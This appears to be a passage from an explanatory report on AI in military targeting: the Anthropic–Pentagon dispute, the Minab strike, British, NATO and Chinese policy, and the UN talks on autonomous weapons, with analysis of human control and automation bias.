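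On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

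In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is a reason to take the petition seriously, but estimating the probability of a rehearing would also require a count of the similar requests that the court refused.

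### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect a president and a Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do and answer for it, but nobody elects Anthropic's managers. A company that makes bombs doesn't choose where the air force drops them, and a commander shouldn't have to ask a software supplier what it means by "autonomous" before an operation. The problem is worse because the word has no settled meaning. One lawyer might say the invented drone isn't "fully" autonomous because an operator can stop it at any moment, though it is clearly autonomous under the directive.

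Anthropic's best argument begins with the fact that the Pentagon accepted the two limits in the contract and later demanded that the company give them up. A company can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and a model's developer may know more than its customers about how the model fails. "Any lawful use" also gives less protection than it seems to, because much of what restrains autonomous weapons in the United States is in Directive 3000.09. The directive is policy, not statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the review it requires.

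Both arguments are fairly strong, partly because they concern different questions. The Pentagon clearly doesn't have to buy a model on terms it dislikes, but it could have let the contract end and bought from another company. The designation also affected companies that had no objection to Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon might answer that ending its own contract would not have been enough, since Claude had entered Maven through Palantir. That explains why it wanted a rule for suppliers, but not why it needed a label that Congress created for security risks.

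Also, a company's limits can control a government only until a competitor offers a similar model without them. Congress could write lasting limits that apply to every supplier, and neither the Pentagon's argument from democracy nor Anthropic's concern about safety is a reason not to.

### What neither limit covered

Neither of Anthropic's limits barred the military from using Claude to help choose targets, as long as a person approved the targets. Both sides would have accepted the hypothetical planning program. Using the hunting drone would have broken Anthropic's terms if Claude had picked out the truck.

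After the Minab strike, Amodei said he didn't know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He argued that even if the military had used Claude for the strike, this would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) quotes the remark and accuses him of shifting the blame to the military.

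He seems to be right about his own contract. The public argument over autonomous weapons therefore left out the most important use of AI in the Gaza and Iran cases, which was software that helped officers approve targets. A limit on that use would need to cover how much time and evidence the officer has, which is harder to write into a contract than a ban.

### Checks outside the chain of command

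In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, who is separate from the commanders who order strikes, published a review of the department's work on preventing civilian harm. The department's 2022 plan for this work included a centre for analysis and training, which federal law requires it to run. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

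The loss of the data platform may matter most for questions about AI, because finding out whether software makes mistaken strikes more or less common requires comparable records of many strikes, including those that went well.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws, heard witnesses on military AI. The hearing began with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A distant drone crew, with or without AI, would probably have missed the look on the man's face, but this one case doesn't show how often soldiers at close range make the wrong decision.

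The witnesses mostly discussed people who approve machine recommendations. Anna Mysyshyn based her doubts about the approval button on Ukraine. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in input can produce very different results in statistical AI systems, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. He wanted special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence software.

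Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked whether the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. He also thought AI could help by detecting changes in images, and told the commission that people decide how much civilian harm is acceptable before any software runs.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the most specific proposal. The Pentagon already has to report civilian casualties to Congress every year, and she wants it to add whether AI was involved. This would be an easy improvement, but it would work only if strike files recorded where a recommendation came from. In Israel, reports to senior commanders didn't show whether the source was an algorithm or a person. If American reports also left this out, a staff could honestly report that AI played no known part in a strike even when it had.

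Congress has struggled to get answers even about a single strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in December.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress can set conditions on the Pentagon's money through its annual defence bill. By July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the fiscal 2027 bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also voted to limit Hegseth's travel budget until he releases the Minab investigation, two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen, and the unedited videos of American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

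Before a committee's version can become law, the House and the full Senate have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Negotiators often drop or soften a committee's provisions, so the final act's requirements on AI or human control may differ from those the committee approved.

Directive 3000.09 has no separate provision on nuclear weapons, so a specific rule requiring a person to make any decision to launch them would also have to come from the final act, an earlier law or another policy.

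## British, NATO and Chinese policy and the United Nations talks

Britain's main rule on human control of weapons is also a policy, which ministers can change without a new law. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The Ministry of Defence was still using that wording in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Its effect, like that of the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", depends largely on what officials consider appropriate.

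### What Britain requires

The 2022 policy gives two examples of sufficient human involvement: supervising the weapon in real time and setting its operating limits beforehand. A commander who limits a truck-targeting drone to one valley for twenty minutes might therefore comply even if nobody watches its video feed.

The ministry also says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". But in 2024 it declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. Without one, it's hard to tell which weapons the statement rules out.

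POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes the policy as "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners also use. The ministry's word, "involvement", is weaker, because an officer who switches on a weapon and walks away is involved in the attack but may have very little control over it.

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's opponents won't accept the same limits. According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of the interview, he insisted that this was consistent with government policy. The policy's wording alone arguably supports him, since the context could include an attack too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use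 of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose the targets. The 2022 phrase doesn't clearly contain such a requirement, so they may have been discussing a change in practice.

Software that recommends targets comes under a different set of British rules, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). These rules apply to AI throughout the ministry, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess the legal, safety and ethical risks, keep reviewing them after the system enters service, and refer the more serious ones to senior officials.

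This policy is formally stronger than the American tenets on responsible AI, which are only a memo, but the people who check compliance work for the same ministry that wants the software.

### The British targeting network

Britain is also building a network called the Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect any sensor to decision-makers and to whichever weapon suits the target. In one of POST's examples, a ground radar detects what may be a tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the software selects the best weapon within reach.

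The British government promised a first version in 2026 and the full network in 2027, with over £1 billion of funding. In June 2026 it added another £1.8 billion, according to *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026). In May 2026, hundreds of soldiers used the network in an exercise as part of Asgard, the Army's own targeting project. Asgard includes a program that combines intelligence, operational plans and target data for commanders, according to *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* (UA.News).

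The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes what the ministry wants from industry. The software must use data from every source to identify possible targets automatically and present them to users. One guiding principle, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for software that can explain its output and for "immutable audit trails", which are records that nobody can alter afterwards. Such a record would help answer the main open question about Minab, which is what the last reviewer saw and for how long.

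The ministry also asks industry how to keep "an assured and auditable record" of decisions, so it doesn't seem to have a solution yet.

When AI is used in the targeting cycle, the ministry requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". This is the only line about who is in charge, and read literally it means that humans assist and something else decides. The ministry almost certainly meant that the AI assists and humans decide, since human operators validate the AI's output in the example that follows. The stated aim of this part of the network is to shorten the whole targeting cycle, and its requirements set no minimum time for human review and no maximum error rate.

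In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* concluded that the network had strong foundations but still had gaps. The institute wants the ministry to publish its technical standards, find more people with the skills to check the systems, and test the network in exercises of realistic size. The size of the exercises also matters for human control, because an officer who copes well with ten recommendations in an exercise may not cope with several hundred.

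### British critics and the ministry's position

In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision software for Asgard over four years. The campaign group Drone Wars UK drew attention to the contracts, and critics told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would inevitably kill more civilians.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because the evidence from Somalia and Gaza can't fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of looser rules for strikes.

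*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), from the research charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If the ministry doesn't count the civilians its strikes kill, neither it nor its critics can show whether faster targeting is safe.

The defence readiness and industry minister, Luke Pollard, has since set out the government's position in an answer to Parliament about the UN talks. He said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force, and must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets. He also argued that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to British personnel and help them operate where an enemy is trying to keep them out. As summarised in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons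 document*, the answer addresses the concern about human control but not the concern about records.

War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) argues for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Both have become more urgent since August, when Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI laboratories, where it can train its own systems on battlefield data. The data is very valuable, but it comes from one war, so a model that has learned to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do worse in a Middle Eastern town.

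### NATO's version of Maven and shared target lists

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 for the command that plans and runs the alliance's operations. According to NATO's announcement, the purchase took six months from when the command first stated its needs, which is very fast for the alliance. NATO did not publish the price.

NATO members adopted a strategy in 2021 that sets the alliance's general rules on AI. They agreed to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", to keep humans clearly responsible and to make AI applications traceable. These principles cover all AI applications, so they apply to Maven. A review board is working to turn the principles into practical standards, but it can't force members to follow them.

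NATO commanders can put targets proposed by many countries on one list, but each member keeps its own law and rules of engagement. For example, most members have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States has not. In past air campaigns, NATO dealt with such differences through national representatives at the operations centre, who could "play a red card" to stop their country's aircraft from attacking a target.

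Suppose staff from country A put a warehouse on the shared list after one analyst accepted the software's detection. Country B requires two independent sources before treating a building as a target. If B's officer sees only that the warehouse is "validated", he may send an aircraft because he assumes that A's staff applied a standard like his own. He needs to know that the detection came from software and which sources support it in order to use his veto properly.

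The representative also needs time to review each target. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At that rate, one national desk staffed around the clock would have about 29 seconds for each target (86,400 seconds ÷ 3,000). Spending half an hour on each would take 63 desks. Reviewing only the targets proposed for his own country's forces would greatly reduce the load, but then he wouldn't see strikes that allies carry out with his country's intelligence.

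The British plans would make such strikes more common. The Challenge Book requires a way to pass British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon. British staff might then identify a building under British rules while the ally fires under its own, as the Americans in Wiesbaden found targets and the Ukrainians fired. A country can use a red card to keep its aircraft on the ground, but not to take back information that an ally already has.

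RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting policies and procedures, partly to avoid hitting the same target twice. Aligning their laws would be very difficult. It should be easier to agree on what each entry in a target list must contain, such as the age of the latest image, the number of independent sources, whether software proposed the target and which country's rules the reviewers applied. Each country's officers could then apply their national standard to the same evidence.

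### What the Chinese military has written and bought

China has not published a detailed rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, work without human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, very few would qualify, because a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding an off switch. The paper is about weapons, so it reveals little about how China treats software that recommends targets.

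Chinese officers have studied Maven closely. In October 2026 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper carried 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), an analysis by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. In their view, Maven went from an experimental tool to part of the American command system when the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme. They describe its functions much as American accounts do, but add that it chooses weapons within set limits on collateral damage.

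Some of their claims go beyond the public evidence. They write that in the American operation in Venezuela, Maven distinguished military from civilian targets in a city and autonomously dispatched forces from a command platform at sea. They also write that it screened more than a thousand important targets in Iran and cut the kill chain to minutes. They cite unnamed foreign media for these accounts, so they may partly be repeating American claims.

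Zhang and Li's list of Maven's weaknesses is more informative about what the PLA might do in a war. Maven recognises targets less reliably under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage. It stores much secret data in one place. It can produce more information than a commander can absorb, and its links to allies depend on each country's data-sharing laws. An opponent could exploit each of these weaknesses, for example by building decoys or flooding American staff with false detections.

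Zhang and Li treat a wrong identification as a technical failure. They don't discuss how much an officer should know before approving a strike, and they don't mention the school in Minab.

Such articles show what Chinese officers are thinking about, but not which systems their commanders use. Purchases are somewhat better evidence of that. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and Chinese state defence companies had made public in 2020, including some for software to recognise targets and support command decisions. But the software ordered may have arrived late or not worked, and the most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public notices.

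The evidence on China is weakest for systems in actual use. For Maven there are public user numbers, a budget and reports from several wars, though many details are missing. Nothing similar is public for a Chinese command system, and China has not fought a large war since 1979. PLA theory and the lack of public information therefore don't settle whether China already has an equivalent of Maven.

### The talks in Geneva

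Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts does most of the drafting. A May 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the British phrase but adds the word "control". It also had a clause on reducing automation bias in these weapons' operators. By November 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

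The convention's members held a review conference that month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument, after which the group will recommend its legal form.

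Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

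In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. An instrument can be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the states that backed the resolution do not necessarily all want a binding treaty now. Britain joined the consensus in Geneva, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient.

### Why recommendation software is mostly outside the talks

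The experts' mandate covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Software such as Lavender or Maven is mostly outside the talks, as it is outside Directive 3000.09, because an officer approves its recommendations. That would change if someone connected the software to a weapon that fires without further approval. The clause on automation bias would likewise cover the supervisor of an autonomous weapon, but not an analyst who has 300 recommendations to read.

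The two kinds of system also create different problems for their users. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An officer who approves a recommendation knows this, but may not know why the target is on the list or whether the reason is still true.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main international text on military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries, including Britain, have endorsed it. These states undertake to train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Their defence staff should be able to audit the methods and data behind the software, and senior officials should oversee its most consequential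 uses.

These provisions fit the Minab case well, because staff who expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence had misunderstood what it could do. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and no outside body checks whether a state follows it. The United States wrote most of it, yet three years later still had staff who misunderstood what their system could do.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts other autonomous weapons. It treats recommendation software separately. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, it argued that such software should help people decide, not replace them, because the legal duties fall on people. It accepted that better information could help commanders protect civilians, but warned that relying too much on a machine's analysis could lead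 to worse decisions.

| | Wording on human control | Does it cover decision-support software? | Who approves | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The phrase covers weapons; the rules on dependable AI cover software too | Commanders approve strikes; senior officials deal with the riskiest AI projects | Inside the ministry |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes | NATO commanders, with each country able to withhold its own forces | A review board works on standards but can't enforce them |
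| China | Rejects weapons that work without any human intervention and can't be stopped | Not in its 2022 paper | Not public | Not public |
| UN expert group, 2025 draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Mostly not | Left to each state | No agreed system |
| Political Declaration | Training for "context-informed judgments" | Yes | Senior officials oversee the most consequential uses | Each state checks itself |
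| ICRC proposals | Human control and judgment | Yes, but separately from the proposed treaty | The people with the legal duties | A binding treaty for weapons; no separate inspection body for software |

### Binding rules or existing law

Supporters of a treaty point out that the national phrases are vague and the governments that wrote them can reinterpret them. Carns reinterpreted Britain's without changing a word of the policy. They also worry about who will get the weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states ban these weapons.

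According to War on the Rocks, a Russian drone with no human involvement killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war in Ukraine.

Governments that oppose a treaty reply that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I obliges its members to review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. National lawyers can assess a particular design and its intended use, whereas a treaty would have to set general rules. If Russia stays out, a treaty would restrict its opponents but not Russian weapons such as the drone that reportedly killed those three civilians.

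This treaty would also be hard to verify because it would have to limit software, which inspectors cannot count as they can missiles. A state could sign it and then change the code on the first day of a war.

The case for relying on existing law would be stronger if outsiders could see how states apply it. Governments rarely publish their weapons reviews, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation of Minab. A treaty could require states to report on their reviews, though it wouldn't automatically make them more open. It would also give other governments a common text to cite when a state broke its promise. Treaties have often influenced countries that never joined them, as Additional Protocol I has influenced the United States.

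Neither side's preferred approach would currently do much about recommendation software. A strict treaty could even encourage its use, because a state could avoid the limits on autonomous weapons by adding an officer who approves every target in a few seconds.

National legal reviews could cover the software sooner. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is arguably wide enough to include a program that chooses what an air force attacks, although states disagree. A useful review would examine both the program and how many false targets officers catch at the rate the force plans to work. Lawyers would have to repeat the review when that rate goes up, because software that 20 analysts can check properly at 100 targets a day may be unsafe at 3,000.
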